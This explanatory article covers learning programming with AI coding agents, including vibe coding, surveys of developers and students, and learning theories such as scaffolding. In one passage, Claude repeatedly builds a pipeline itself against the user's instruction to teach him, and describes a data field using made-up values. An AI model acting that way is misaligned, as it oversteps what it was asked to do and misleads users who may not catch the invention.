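# Learning technical skills by working with AI agents

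## What it means to learn by working with an AI agent

Learning by working with an AI agent means picking up a technical skill, most often programming, while building something with an AI system that writes some or all of the code. The learner starts with something they want to build, such as a website or a small app, and encounters databases, error messages and security as they come up in the project, rather than in an order chosen by a teacher, as in a course or tutorial. Whether this is becoming a main way to learn such skills depends partly on how many people work like this and partly on what they can do afterwards without the AI.

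Stack Overflow's *A new worst coder has entered the chat* (2025) is an unusually frank account of one such project. The writer, who works for the programmers' question-and-answer site, could not code and did not know where to find the terminal, the window for typing commands, on her computer. For a contest in useless apps, she asked Bolt, a tool that builds software from a plain-English description, for an app "like Yelp but for bad bathrooms". Ten minutes later she had an app that launched but could not accept reviews. She spent about 45 minutes troubleshooting by pasting error messages she did not understand into Bolt, which changed the code. Eventually the app worked, and her colleagues began rating bathrooms.

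Then one of them asked whether she knew what JSON and Redis were. Her app used both (JSON is a text format for data, Redis a data store), but she did not really know what either was. He could also see, without opening the code, that the app's data was unprotected. Friends who program found the code almost impossible to follow and noticed that it had no tests. Without Bolt, she could not have repaired the app, let alone built another. Most of what she learned seems to have come from the people who looked at the app afterwards.

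The same article describes a friend of hers, a theoretical physicist who had to learn to code quickly for a new job. When he couldn't fix a bug, he asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to explain it, and he told her that this helped the next time he met a similar one. Her way of working is delegation, which means having the AI do the work with little thought about how. His is explanation-seeking use, which means asking about concepts, reasons or one's own attempt while doing the thinking oneself. The contrast is only suggestive, because he also had a doctorate and a job that depended on the outcome, and either might explain his progress just as well as his questions do.

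### From pair programming to coding agents

Much of the vocabulary for working with AI agents comes from pair programming, an older practice between people. Williams's *Pair Programming* defines it as two programmers working side by side at one computer on the same design, algorithm, code or test. The driver types, while the navigator watches for slips, such as a call to the wrong method, and for mistakes in direction that would leave the finished program unable to do its job. They talk the whole time. Agile Alliance, which promotes the methods that made pairing popular, expects the two to swap roles every few minutes and warns that pairing brings no benefit unless both stay engaged. Over a session, then, both partners write code, take part in decisions and check each other's work.

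GitHub (2021), the site where many programmers store and share their code, borrowed the term when it introduced Copilot as "your AI pair programmer". At that point Copilot was a code completion tool that suggested the next line or a whole function as the programmer typed. The programmer could check each suggestion before accepting it, wrote the rest of the code, and decided what the program should do and how. Copilot was a limited partner because it did some of the driver's typing but little of what a navigator does.

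A chat assistant answers questions and writes code in a conversation. It may write most of the lines, but the person still decides what to ask for and where the code goes. They also have to fit the code into their own files and run it, which gives them at least a chance to read it. *Agentic Education* (Naboulsi, 2026) groups chat with code completion because the human remains the driver in both.

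A coding agent edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until a software task is done. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. A program sends the task to a large language model, the kind of AI system that produces text and code from a prompt. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running the tests, the program carries it out, in some set-ups after asking the user's permission. It then adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as complete. The AI writes nearly everything and makes many decisions about how to do the task. The person sets the goal and, in principle, checks the result. Naboulsi describes this as a change from driver to reviewer.

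People working with an agent don't have to look at its code. *Agentic Programming* (2026) uses its title term only for work in which people review the agent's code, often in detail, and distinguishes this from vibe coding, in which they forget that the code exists. The bathroom app was an example of vibe coding. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) instead planned new features and reviewed the output meticulously.

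Checking code can also take far longer than writing it. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes a primary-school teacher with no programming background who got an app for managing school trips in about seven minutes. Testing it took more than 24 working hours. The teacher tested how the app behaved, while her co-author, a computer scientist, examined the database design, which the teacher had no training to do.

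Agents became everyday tools in 2025. In February of that year, Anthropic's announcement *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* offered programmers a limited preview of an agent that could edit files, write and run tests, and use command-line tools. A year later, Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents and estimated that 22 to 29 per cent had adopted one. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls that he had to correct Claude Code too often to use it daily until Anthropic released the model Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and *November Inflection* (2026) dates the turning point in reliability to the same month. An experiment on learning that used an earlier model therefore tested a weaker AI than people have now.

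At the end of 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rates each agent by how long a task takes a human when the agent's predicted chance of completing it is 50 per cent, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard the group applies to an employee. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, also finds areas where the newest Claude model is much worse than people, but writes that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors and so are harder to describe. A beginner would find it hard to notice such weaknesses.

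### Performance with the AI and without it

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the AI is available. Unaided performance is how well the same person does without it, at once or after a delay, and a change in it is what "learning" means here. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the distinction in symbols. Let *Y* be the immediate output, such as the finished app. Let *K*₀ be what the person can do without the tool at the start, and *K*₁ what they can do without it after a period of use, including on new problems and after time has passed. Learning is then the difference:

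Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

Δ*K* does not necessarily increase with *Y*. The person and the agent produce the output together, so it can improve while the person's share of the work shrinks. One would expect a working app both from someone who understood every file and from someone who pasted error messages for 45 minutes.

A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Fan reviews, shows that students can perform better with AI while learning less. About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with an AI tutor. Students with an ordinary version of the tutor did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores were 127 per cent higher than those of students without AI, and the researchers detected no deficit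 in the exam.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent users produced more accurate games but understood their own code less well. Students who had done better on a background quiz also built better games if they used the chatbot, but not if they used the agent, where nearly everyone's game was good. Quiz scores still predicted which agent users understood their code, but the quality of their games no longer indicated how much they knew.

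The study does not measure learning as Fan defines it. Balepur and colleagues point out that understanding a program one has just submitted is different from having a skill that carries over to the next program. In their follow-up task, students extended the game without the agent, but all of them could still use the limited chatbot.

### Failed formation, atrophy and over-reliance

People who worry about AI and skill often conflate three problems that affect different people and need different remedies. Skill formation is the growth of unaided performance in someone who does not yet have the skill. It fails when a person finishes project after project but can do no more alone than before. Skill atrophy is the decline of unaided performance in someone who already had the skill. Over-reliance is accepting a particular piece of output that should have been checked or rejected. It can happen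 to an expert the first time they use a tool, without changing their skill.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025, in a post that *Vibe Coding* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that he always pressed "Accept All" and no longer read the changes. This does little harm when an experienced programmer is building a throwaway weekend project, but it would be over-reliance if the project held customers' passwords. Years of working this way might also weaken a programmer's ability to read and write code. A beginner who works this way from the start may never acquire that ability.

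A professional can also be a beginner. Fan treats skill formation as specific to one person, in one domain, at one time, so a professional engineer who takes up an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code) is forming a skill there while using existing skills in the rest of their work.

Failed skill formation, atrophy and over-reliance also require different evidence. To detect failed formation, researchers compare how well learners perform unaided after practising with or without AI. To detect atrophy, they need an earlier score showing that the same people were once competent, since a poor score today could also mean that they never had the skill. To detect over-reliance, researchers let people use the AI during the test and measure how often they accept output that the researchers know is wrong.

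*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, from non-coders to professional developers. All the groups recognised that the results had limitations, but their ability to evaluate, debug and verify the code depended on experience. So someone who never develops these skills will over-rely on AI later, even if they already know they should check the code and would learn nothing new from an on-screen warning.

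### How to read the evidence

Stories of successful projects don't measure what people could do beforehand, so they can't show how much people learned. In Platformer's *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer*, a journalist who calls himself "not a technical person" builds a personal website in about an hour. But he had been making simple websites since 1998, and his partner, who works at Anthropic, had installed the tool for him.

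Experiments randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, so that talent, motivation and experience fall roughly evenly across the groups and a later difference probably comes from the AI. The control group works without the AI or with something else, and that choice greatly affects what the experiment can show. Balepur and colleagues compared an agent to a restricted chatbot, so their result does not show how either group would have done against students with no AI.

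Researchers usually randomise only which tool people get, not how they use it, and Fan found no study that had randomised how people use it. In the agent group of the web-game experiment, the seven students who accepted changes file by file answered 78 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, against 62 per cent for the six who let changes through automatically. But the students who reviewed each file had also scored higher on the background quiz before using the agent, 71 per cent against 60, so the difference in comprehension doesn't show that careful review teaches.

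The timing of a test also matters, because a test right after practice partly measures what is still fresh, while a delayed test shows what has lasted. Among the trials Fan reviews, Barcaui (2025) gave a surprise test 45 days after study, and people who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores, and most of the gain remained after one week.

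Different tests have different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely scores typically spread around their average. The effect is the difference between the two group averages divided by that spread; Cohen's *d* and Hedges' *g* are versions of it. Suppose 30 people practise with an AI and 30 without, and all then take the same test alone. The AI group averages 52 points, the control group 60, and the SD within each group is 16:

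(52 − 60) / 16 = −0.5 SD

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the AI group did worse than about 69 per cent of the control group. The groups still overlap heavily. If one person were picked at random from each group, the AI learner would score higher more than a third of the time. The same eight-point difference would have been an effect of only −0.25 if the standard deviation had been 32.

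Small groups also make estimates imprecise. With 30 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval around an effect of −0.5 SD runs from roughly −1 to zero, so the experiment could barely rule out that the AI made no difference. With 200 in each group, it would run from about −0.7 to −0.3. Balepur and colleagues found a comprehension gap larger than 0.80 SD, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. They had 27 students in each group, and at that size a measured gap of 0.80 SD is compatible with a true gap of 0.25 SD or of well over 1 SD.

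## How far learners have moved from tutorials to AI partners

People who recommend learning by building with an AI disagree about whether it replaces courses and tutorials or works alongside them. In *The End of Courses*, Shvartsman, who manages engineers at a software company, argues that it replaces them. He describes the old route as a fixed sequence of reading the book, buying the 40-hour video course, following the tutorial, building a toy project and only then attempting something real. He thinks learners should now start with the real project and pick up theory as they need it, because an agent can build an application in minutes. Despite his title, he doesn't expect courses to disappear, and he values an eight-minute lesson on a single design choice more than ever, but he says a long course is no longer a prerequisite. Butler (2026) argues similarly in *I'm Learning Go the Way I Learned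 Python*. He worries about engineers who ship code they don't understand, and writes that "the fix isn't a course" but learning built into the work.

Shvartsman expects people who simply accept an agent's output to learn little, so he tells them to ask which alternatives the agent rejected, argue with it even when it is probably right, and sometimes work out an answer without it. His claim is therefore about what a disciplined learner could do, which may be far from what most people do.

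The weaker claim is that students use AI alongside other ways of learning. *AI as a tutor* (Harlan, Ly and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim, based on research by DORA, a Google team that studies software development. The team interviewed 11 students in technical subjects at the University of California, Berkeley, and surveyed 85. All 11 interviewees called AI a "tutor" or "teacher", and they used it to supplement professors and teaching assistants, whose time is limited. Survey respondents most often used AI to find and fix errors in code and to explain new concepts. The team left open whether AI would eventually replace some classroom teaching. The students were describing their own habits, and those who have AI do their homework have good reason not to tell an interviewer.

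Dave Thomas, a programmer who writes as pragdave, answers "yes and no" in *Should People Learning to Code Use AI?* He recommends vibe coding to someone who only wants a working app. He argues that someone who wants a career in software should write code by hand and make mistakes, because mistakes and frustration are the feedback that builds intuition. Similarly, he says children with phones still need arithmetic, more to sense that twelve divided by three is more than twelve divided by six than to know what seven times nine is. A programmer needs a similar sense to notice when an AI is heading the wrong way. Thomas would let learners hand a kind of task to AI once they understand it. He has tried telling an assistant to help only up to a certain level, without much success.

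Teachers have related worries. Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told IBM that instructors can no longer treat a working program as a sign of understanding, as they used to. Her colleague Michael Hilton sees some students prompt until something runs, while others ask for small pieces and inspect each one. He thinks the second group builds stronger mental models. Anna Gutowska, an engineer at IBM, sees many learners skip the foundations of computer science. In JetBrains' *Learning to Code in the Age of AI* (2026), Ardit Sulce calls struggle an essential part of learning, though he teaches programming on the course site Udemy and has a financial interest in selling courses.

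Shvartsman and Thomas agree that passive use teaches little, but they disagree about beginners. Shvartsman thinks beginners can get the understanding they need by questioning a finished program, whereas Thomas thinks they need some of it beforehand to know what to question.

### An experienced engineer learns dbt

In *Claude the Instructor* (2026), Robin Moffatt describes using Claude Code in February 2026 to learn dbt, a tool for organising data processing. Users write each step as a query in SQL, the standard language for working with databases, and dbt works out which steps depend on which, runs them in order and stores the results as tables.

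Moffatt had spent more than ten years helping people learn technologies, and the year before he had written a working SQL pipeline for flood-monitoring data from the UK's Environment Agency. He had tried dbt a few years earlier without really grasping it. So he already knew the data, SQL and what the finished system should do, and had only dbt to learn.

He gave Claude his old scripts and told it to teach him dbt as he moved the pipeline across, not to move it for him. Claude wrote this instruction into a file that it reads at the start of each session, but it still kept starting to build the pipeline itself. At one point he had to interrupt because it had gone through five steps without explaining anything or letting him write a line of code.

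The teaching went better once he insisted on it. When he had to write a snapshot, a dbt feature for tracking changes in a table, he didn't know where to begin. Claude gave him a skeleton with blanks, such as the name of the column that identifies each monitoring station, and a hint for each blank. He could also ask about side issues, such as uv, a tool for installing Python software. Claude told him what he needed to know about it for this project, and he moved on.

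Some of Claude's advice was bad. It suggested a query that selects every column instead of only the ones needed, because this was just a learning project. It also described a data field using made-up example values. Moffatt objected to both, and Claude then looked up the real values in the database. He had noticed the made-up values because the descriptions contradicted something he and Claude had agreed on earlier. A newcomer to databases might well have accepted both the query and the description.

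When the project needed Python code for Dagster, a tool that runs pipelines on a schedule, he stopped learning and had Claude write it. He says he doesn't understand this code and could fix it with Claude but not on his own. He therefore chose to seek explanations for dbt and to delegate the Dagster code. He calls the experience great and considers Claude better than books, tutorials and training courses, but he thinks people who prefer structure, or have to follow a curriculum, would need a set path and stricter limits. He doesn't report trying to use dbt without Claude afterwards, so how much of it he can now do alone is unknown.

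### What developers and students report

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 16,664 respondents answered a question about where they look for answers. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83 per cent chose "Search online" and 70 per cent "Ask an AI agent". The two options overlap because search engines now often show their own AI-written answers.

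People can also look up an answer without learning a skill. The most common use of AI in the survey, reported by about two-thirds, was generating code in areas they already knew. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) adds that about half used it to understand a codebase that was new to them. That is closer to learning, although someone could ask for a summary and soon forget it.

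Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller survey that dealt directly with learning. The company designed it with OpenAI and polled almost 900 users in February 2026. Of these, 64 per cent used AI to learn, up from 44 per cent in the 2025 annual survey and 37 per cent in 2024. Among early-career developers, 36 per cent turned to AI first, as did 39 per cent of those in mid-career. Among experienced developers, 29 per cent turned first to AI and 30 per cent to technical documentation.

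The real rise was probably smaller than 20 points. Stack Overflow invited people to the poll with a post called *Are you learning with AI?* (2026), so people who were learning with AI had more reason to respond. The annual survey covers many other subjects, so they had no extra reason to answer it.

Very few people learn with AI alone. In the February poll, only 1 per cent did, while 58 per cent used both AI and technical documentation. Major League Hacking's *The data is in* reports a similar pattern in the organisation's census of mostly new developers. The organisation, which runs events for student programmers and helps companies market their tools to them, found that 75 per cent used AI to learn technical skills, 71 per cent used YouTube and 59 per cent took online courses. Only 3 per cent of the AI learners used nothing else. AI learners were more likely than other respondents to take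 online courses (61 per cent against 53) and to watch YouTube (73 against 63), though this may be because keen learners use more of everything. Major League Hacking gives no sample size.

These answers are crude evidence against the idea that AI has replaced courses and tutorials, because a person who works with an agent for 50 hours and opens one page of documentation counts as using both. Respondents also weren't asked whether they studied before or after they built something, and a change in that order is what matters most to Shvartsman.

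It is also unclear how many learners work with agents rather than chat assistants. In Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), the share of student respondents using AI tools rose from 63.0 per cent in 2024 to 73.3 per cent in 2025, but 28.4 per cent used agents in 2025 and 44.1 per cent had no plans to. Among developers in general, use of agents almost doubled from 31 per cent in 2025 to 59 per cent in a smaller survey in April 2026. Student use may have risen too, but the 2025 figure is too old to show whether it did. The share of students with a favourable view of AI fell from 72.2 per cent in 2024 to 52.8 per cent in 2025, even as more of them used it.

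None of these figures comes from a random sample. Our World in Data (2026) points out that anyone can take the annual Stack Overflow survey and that the company promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The survey is therefore likely to miss people who learned entirely with an AI and never had a reason to visit Stack Overflow.

Changes in survey wording can also produce apparent trends. Stack Overflow reports that the share of respondents with some trust in AI output rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 87 per cent in 2026. But the 87 per cent includes everyone who chose "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" or said they trusted output they could easily verify. The 2025 options were degrees of trust with a neutral answer in the middle, so many people could have given a different answer in 2026 without changing their minds.

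### Question sites, courses and bootcamps

In the 2026 survey, 64 per cent of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16 per cent visited more often to check where an AI's answer came from. Stack Overflow also notes that search engines used to send people to its pages, whereas AI summaries and chatbots don't, even when they draw on its answers. So visits can fall while people keep learning from what other programmers wrote, because they may be reading it second-hand through AI.

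Visits to documentation have also become hard to interpret, because agents can account for many of them. Major League Hacking reports that Mintlify, which hosts documentation for software makers, said agents now make up two-thirds of visits to its pages, up from 15 per cent at the start of the year. Traffic could therefore grow while fewer people read the pages.

Long video courses seem to have lost much of their audience. Boot.dev, which sells programming courses, writes that hours-long YouTube courses drew millions of views in 2019, and that the same channels now struggle to reach 50,000 with new ones. Searches for "learn to code" have held up, so a general loss of interest probably doesn't explain the drop. AI is a plausible cause, but new videos also compete with years of older free courses and have had less time to collect views. Boot.dev reports around 1,300 new registrations a day,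 which suggests that some learners still want a structured course.

They may want one partly because they still see value in the skill. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey by the job site DevITJobs, with 15,729 responses, in which 82 per cent of IT professionals thought learning to code was worthwhile. These people already had the skill, though, so beginners may see it differently.

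The evidence on bootcamps, short intensive courses that prepare people for programming jobs, is weaker still. Shvartsman writes that the industry shrank painfully in 2024 and 2025 and that programmes closed if they didn't rebuild around AI. He gives no source and warns that he hasn't checked all his claims. Jenney, in *Learn to Code and Then Never Write Code Ever Again*, also mentions closures, without giving figures, and layoffs at technology companies. The layoffs matter because people pay for bootcamps to get jobs. If employers hire fewer juniors, bootcamps will lose students even if nobody learns from AI instead.

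### What usage records can and cannot show

Companies that run AI systems can see what people do with them, without relying on what people remember or admit. Anthropic's study of 574,740 student conversations is the largest student dataset that Fan reviews. Anthropic classified about 47 per cent of the conversations as "Direct", in which the student gave an instruction and received the output with minimal engagement. Students most often delegated creating (39.8 per cent) and analysing (30.2 per cent), which educators usually rank among the more demanding kinds of thinking. In Anthropic's later figures, coursework makes up roughly one in eight of all conversations.

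This is less flattering than the Berkeley students' account, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The same student can ask for an explanation at one time and a finished answer at another, and about half the conversations were not "Direct". Fan gives no separate figure for programming. The "Direct" label also covers very different situations. When Moffatt had Claude install uv, he didn't miss anything he wanted to learn. A beginner who sent an equally short instruction might have skipped what the exercise was meant to teach. Anthropic cautioned that such labels can't establish an effect on learning.

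Fan turns this caution into a general argument about measurement. Usage records show the task, the style of the exchange and the output, but not what the person could do alone before or after, and usually not whether the person was trying to learn. An engineer who asks for a sorting function she has written many times and a student who has never written one can leave identical records. Fan calls the skill people already have the "stock", and argues that companies and governments now watch its use much more closely than they watch skill formation.

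The records also come mostly from kinds of work where people are already skilled. Fan compared Anthropic's figures for AI use in 670 US occupations with the education each occupation requires. Average exposure to AI was 12 to 13 per cent in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and below 1 per cent in those that require little preparation. The comparison is between occupations, so it doesn't measure any particular user's skill, but it is a reason not to treat the productivity gains in such data as evidence about beginners.

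Knowing which product people used would not show how much thought they put in, because a student can click through hints without thinking or study a full answer line by line.

Researchers could try to fill the gap by comparing students' conversations with their grades, as Fan did with public data on 181 university students. The students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the difference can't be attributed to AI. Fan proposes instead to link the conversations of consenting students to tests of their unaided performance on the same topics, before and after use. The effects may be only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the study would need thousands of students. The idea is plausible because researchers already track learning from the records of dedicated tutoring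 programs, which log every step a student takes, though general-purpose assistants aren't set up to do this.

So far, surveys and logs indicate that AI has become one of the most common ways to learn among the people they reach, and that nearly everyone who uses it also uses something else. They don't show how learners divide their time, or how many beginners have moved from chat assistants to agents. They also don't show whether a student who asks an AI for help every day is learning faster than earlier students did or hardly learning at all.

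## Why working with an AI could teach a skill or prevent it

Theories of learning give reasons to expect either result. Most predate coding agents by decades and come from classrooms and laboratories, so their predictions depend on which step of an AI session one applies them to.

The usual argument for learning by building is that people learn by doing. *The Process of Experiential Learning* (Kolb, 2014) describes this as a four-stage cycle in which a person has an experience, reflects on it, forms a general idea, and tries the idea out, which leads to a new experience. For example, a programmer might start the cycle by adding a customer list to a web page and finding that the page becomes slow. She notices that the delay grows with the list, concludes that her program queries the database once per customer, and completes the cycle by rewriting it to make a single query.

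According to Kolb, people learn when an experience differs from what they expected. In an AI session, this happens when the program runs and does something surprising. Someone using a chat assistant usually runs the code and sees the error. A coding agent may fix several errors before the person looks at anything, so the person gets a finished app and few surprises. A novice may also have no expectation except that the app will hopefully work. Experienced programmers have more specific expectations, as Robin Moffatt did when he caught data values that Claude had made up, so they should learn more from the same session.

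In Kolb's theory, learning requires reflection as well as action. Kolb uses the educator Paulo Freire's word "activism" for action without reflection, and cites the philosopher John Dewey's view that the crucial problem in education is getting learners to postpone action until they have observed and judged. Someone who pastes each error message straight back into an AI tool skips that observation and judgment. The theory therefore predicts that vibe coding teaches little, however many apps a person makes. It can't predict how little, because Kolb treats learning as a process and objects to defining it by outcomes such as test scores.

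### Apprentices and tutors

Collins, Brown and Newman (1987), in *Cognitive apprenticeship*, proposed teaching reading, writing and mathematics somewhat as tailors teach their trade. Because a student can't watch a teacher think the way an apprentice can watch a tailor sew, the teacher has to think aloud. AFT's *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a later account from an American teachers' union, sets out the steps. The expert does the task while explaining it, then watches the learner try, gives hints, takes over the parts the learner can't yet manage, and gradually withdraws this help. Learners also explain their own reasoning, compare it with the expert's, and eventually choose their own problems.

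The method was modelled partly on a way of teaching reading in which teacher and pupils take turns leading the discussion of a paragraph. In a pilot with poor readers, comprehension scores rose from 15 to 85 per cent after about twenty sessions and were still at 60 per cent six months later. The scores compare pupils before and after a package of techniques, so they don't show which part worked. AFT thinks it was crucial that the pupils listened to the teacher knowing they would soon have to lead the discussion themselves.

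The plan an AI gives before it writes code, or the commentary an agent produces as it opens files and runs tests, is the equivalent of thinking aloud. A novice could learn from these what an experienced programmer would check first. But people who watch an agent don't normally have to do the next task themselves, so they may follow the commentary less closely. Experts have little to learn from it in their own field, but they are beginners again in an unfamiliar one, as Moffatt was with dbt.

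Apprenticeship also partly supports Shvartsman's advice to start with a real project. Apprentice tailors sew garments from pieces that someone else has cut before they learn to cut cloth, so they understand the whole garment before they work on the details. An agent can likewise supply ready-made parts of an app. But the apprentices later learn to cut, and they make simple underwear before blouses with collars and pockets. A beginner who builds whatever app they want has no master to choose a suitable next task.

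Gradually withdrawing help is central to "scaffolding", a term that the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross applied to tutoring in 1976. Scaffolding is help that lets a novice do something they couldn't do alone. In *The Why?*, a talk he first gave in 2002, Wood (2021) says tutors must move from doing the task, to guiding the learner, to fading out. He considers the self-restraint this takes a fundamental problem in teaching.

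Wood's example is a pair of six-year-olds counting money. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one. The girl picked it up, said "ten", and slowly counted on through the pennies. On his next turn the boy counted correctly, and the following day he solved various similar problems on his own. Wood had deliberately chosen children who were on the verge of this discovery, and he says most of the other helpers were much less skilled. Some knew how to count the money but couldn't fit their help to what the other child was doing.

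Scaffolding matters when an AI could either give a hint or complete the task. Agents are designed to complete tasks, so the user has to ask them to hold back and may have to insist, as Moffatt did. The theory predicts that novices will benefit from a lot of help at first, but will remain dependent on it if the amount stays the same from one project to the next. Experts need much less help, perhaps only a hint about an unfamiliar command.

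A larger study failed to replicate the best-known experiment on scaffolding. *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* (Wood, Wood and Middleton, 1978) tested the rule that a tutor should give more help after a failure and less after a success. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, points out that the experiment had only eight children per teaching method and reported implausibly large effects of 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated it with 285 children, and those taught by the rule did no better than those taught in the other ways. The eight children taught by the rule in the original experiment had attempted the task unusually often, so Hendrick suggests they may simply have been keener.

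The replication weakens the case for an AI tutor that mechanically adjusts its help after every right or wrong answer. But it compared different kinds of help for three-year-olds, so it doesn't show that help can stay in place forever. Wood later wrote that he could no longer say in advance how long a learner should struggle before a tutor steps in.

Good tutors don't necessarily withhold much help. Merrill, Reiser and colleagues (1994), in *Tutoring*, recorded human tutors teaching the programming language LISP and concluded that the tutors succeeded by very actively leading the problem solving. According to McLaren, in *The Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning*, help gets a stuck student moving but can reduce the motivation to learn independently, while withholding it makes students think but can leave them frustrated and unsure what to do next.

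### When beginners should see the answer

There is good evidence for giving novices the answer. Likourezos and Kalyuga cite multiple studies in which novices learned more from worked examples, which are problems presented with every step of their solutions, than from trying to solve problems with little guidance. The usual explanation is that people can hold only a small amount of information in mind at once, in what is called working memory. Searching for a solution uses most of a novice's working memory and leaves little for noticing why the solution works.

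The advantage of extra guidance can reverse as people gain expertise. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned more when given line-by-line translations and explanations, but Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone. Researchers have tested this reversal much more widely than the scaffolding rule. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 60 studies with almost 6,000 people.

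When a chat assistant answers a question with a short piece of code and explains each step, it produces something like a worked example. A novice who studies it should learn more than one who struggles alone for an hour, which counts against Dave Thomas's advice to write code by hand. For an expert, the same explanation is mostly unnecessary, and they would learn more by trying the problem first.

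Most of what an agent builds is a poor worked example. The bathroom app contained a solution, but its author saw none of the reasoning behind it, and the app had far more code than she could hold in mind.

### Difficulty, producing answers and offloading

Fan's argument for expecting people to learn less with AI is based on what the psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call desirable difficulties. Practice that feels harder, because people have to recall things from memory or find and correct their own mistakes, often leads to longer-lasting learning than easier practice. If an AI removes this effort by default, it also removes chances to learn. People working with an AI face this difficulty when a test fails or they can't remember a command, and they can either try for a few minutes themselves or ask the AI immediately.

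A difficulty is desirable only if the learner has some chance of overcoming it. A programmer with a year's experience can probably learn from tracking down a bug, while someone who can't read the error message may just get stuck. Fan cites a semester-long trial with 329 students by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), in which the odds that students revised their work were roughly three times as high when AI feedback gave directions as when it prompted them to reflect. Students who received only prompts often did nothing with them, though revising work is not the same as learning from it. Experts can cope with greater difficulties, but fixing a kind of bug they have seen many times probably teaches them little.

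People also tend to remember an answer better if they produced it than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Someone who works out "cold" from the clue "opposite of hot, begins with c" is more likely to remember it than someone who reads both words. Similarly, a programmer who writes an attempt before seeing the AI's code, then compares the two, should remember more than one who only reads the AI's code. Experts can sketch a whole design first. Novices may be able to fill in only a blank or two, but they still have to produce something. By the same reasoning, even careful review of an agent's code teaches less than writing it.

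This need not contradict the evidence on worked examples, since a novice can read one solution and then write the next one unaided. AI sessions often leave out the unaided writing because the project doesn't require the person to write the code again once it works.

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work such as recall, planning or checking to a tool. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) cite the psychologists Risko and Gilbert for the possibility that offloading reduces learning by removing the effort that builds durable knowledge. Fan divides the mental work of a task into functions such as planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting. A code completion tool takes over part of the generating, but an agent can take over all five functions.

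Whether offloading work to an AI does harm depends on what the person wants to learn. Experts who offload routine code have more attention for difficult decisions, though they get less practice writing that code. Novices risk offloading the work that would teach them what they set out to learn, and they may not know enough to recognize it.

### A model of tutoring and delegation

Contractor and Reyes built a mathematical model to interpret their finding that students with access to AI learned more. In the model, a student writes an essay on an unfamiliar topic and divides effort between research, *r*, and writing, *w*. Both produce knowledge:

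K = θr·r + θw·w

The two θs are the returns, meaning the knowledge gained from each unit of effort. The quality of the essay depends on the writing and on how much of the student's knowledge shows in it, which φ measures:

Q = w + φK

The student values knowledge at ωK per unit and quality at ωQ per unit. Effort has a quadratic cost, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last, and a higher μ makes all effort less costly. The student chooses *r* and *w* to make this total as large as possible:

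U = ωK·K + ωQ·Q − (r² + w²)/(2μ)

It pays to add effort until the benefit of a little more equals its cost. Setting the derivatives with respect to *r* and *w* to zero gives the best choices without AI:

r = μ(ωK + φωQ)θr

w = μ[(ωK + φωQ)θw + ωQ]

Writing has an additional ωQ because it improves the essay directly as well as through knowledge.

Suppose φ is 0.5 and every other constant is 1. These values keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of real students. The total becomes 1.5r + 2.5w − (r² + w²)/2, so the student chooses r = 1.5 and w = 2.5. Knowledge is 4, and the quality of the essay is 2.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5.

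Now suppose the student uses AI as a tutor, which raises the return to research by τ. With τ = 0.5, a unit of research yields 1.5 units of knowledge, each worth 1.5 to the student, so research rises to 2.25. Writing stays at 2.5. Total knowledge is then 1.5 × 2.25 + 2.5 = 5.875. Knowledge from research more than doubles, from 1.5 to 3.375, because the student does more research and learns more from each unit.

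If the student has the AI write the essay instead, the essay's quality no longer depends on what the student does or knows, so the only remaining reason to make an effort is the value of the knowledge itself. The student chooses r = 1 and w = 1, perhaps taking a few notes. Each unit of effort still teaches as much as before, but the student puts in less effort, so knowledge falls to 2.

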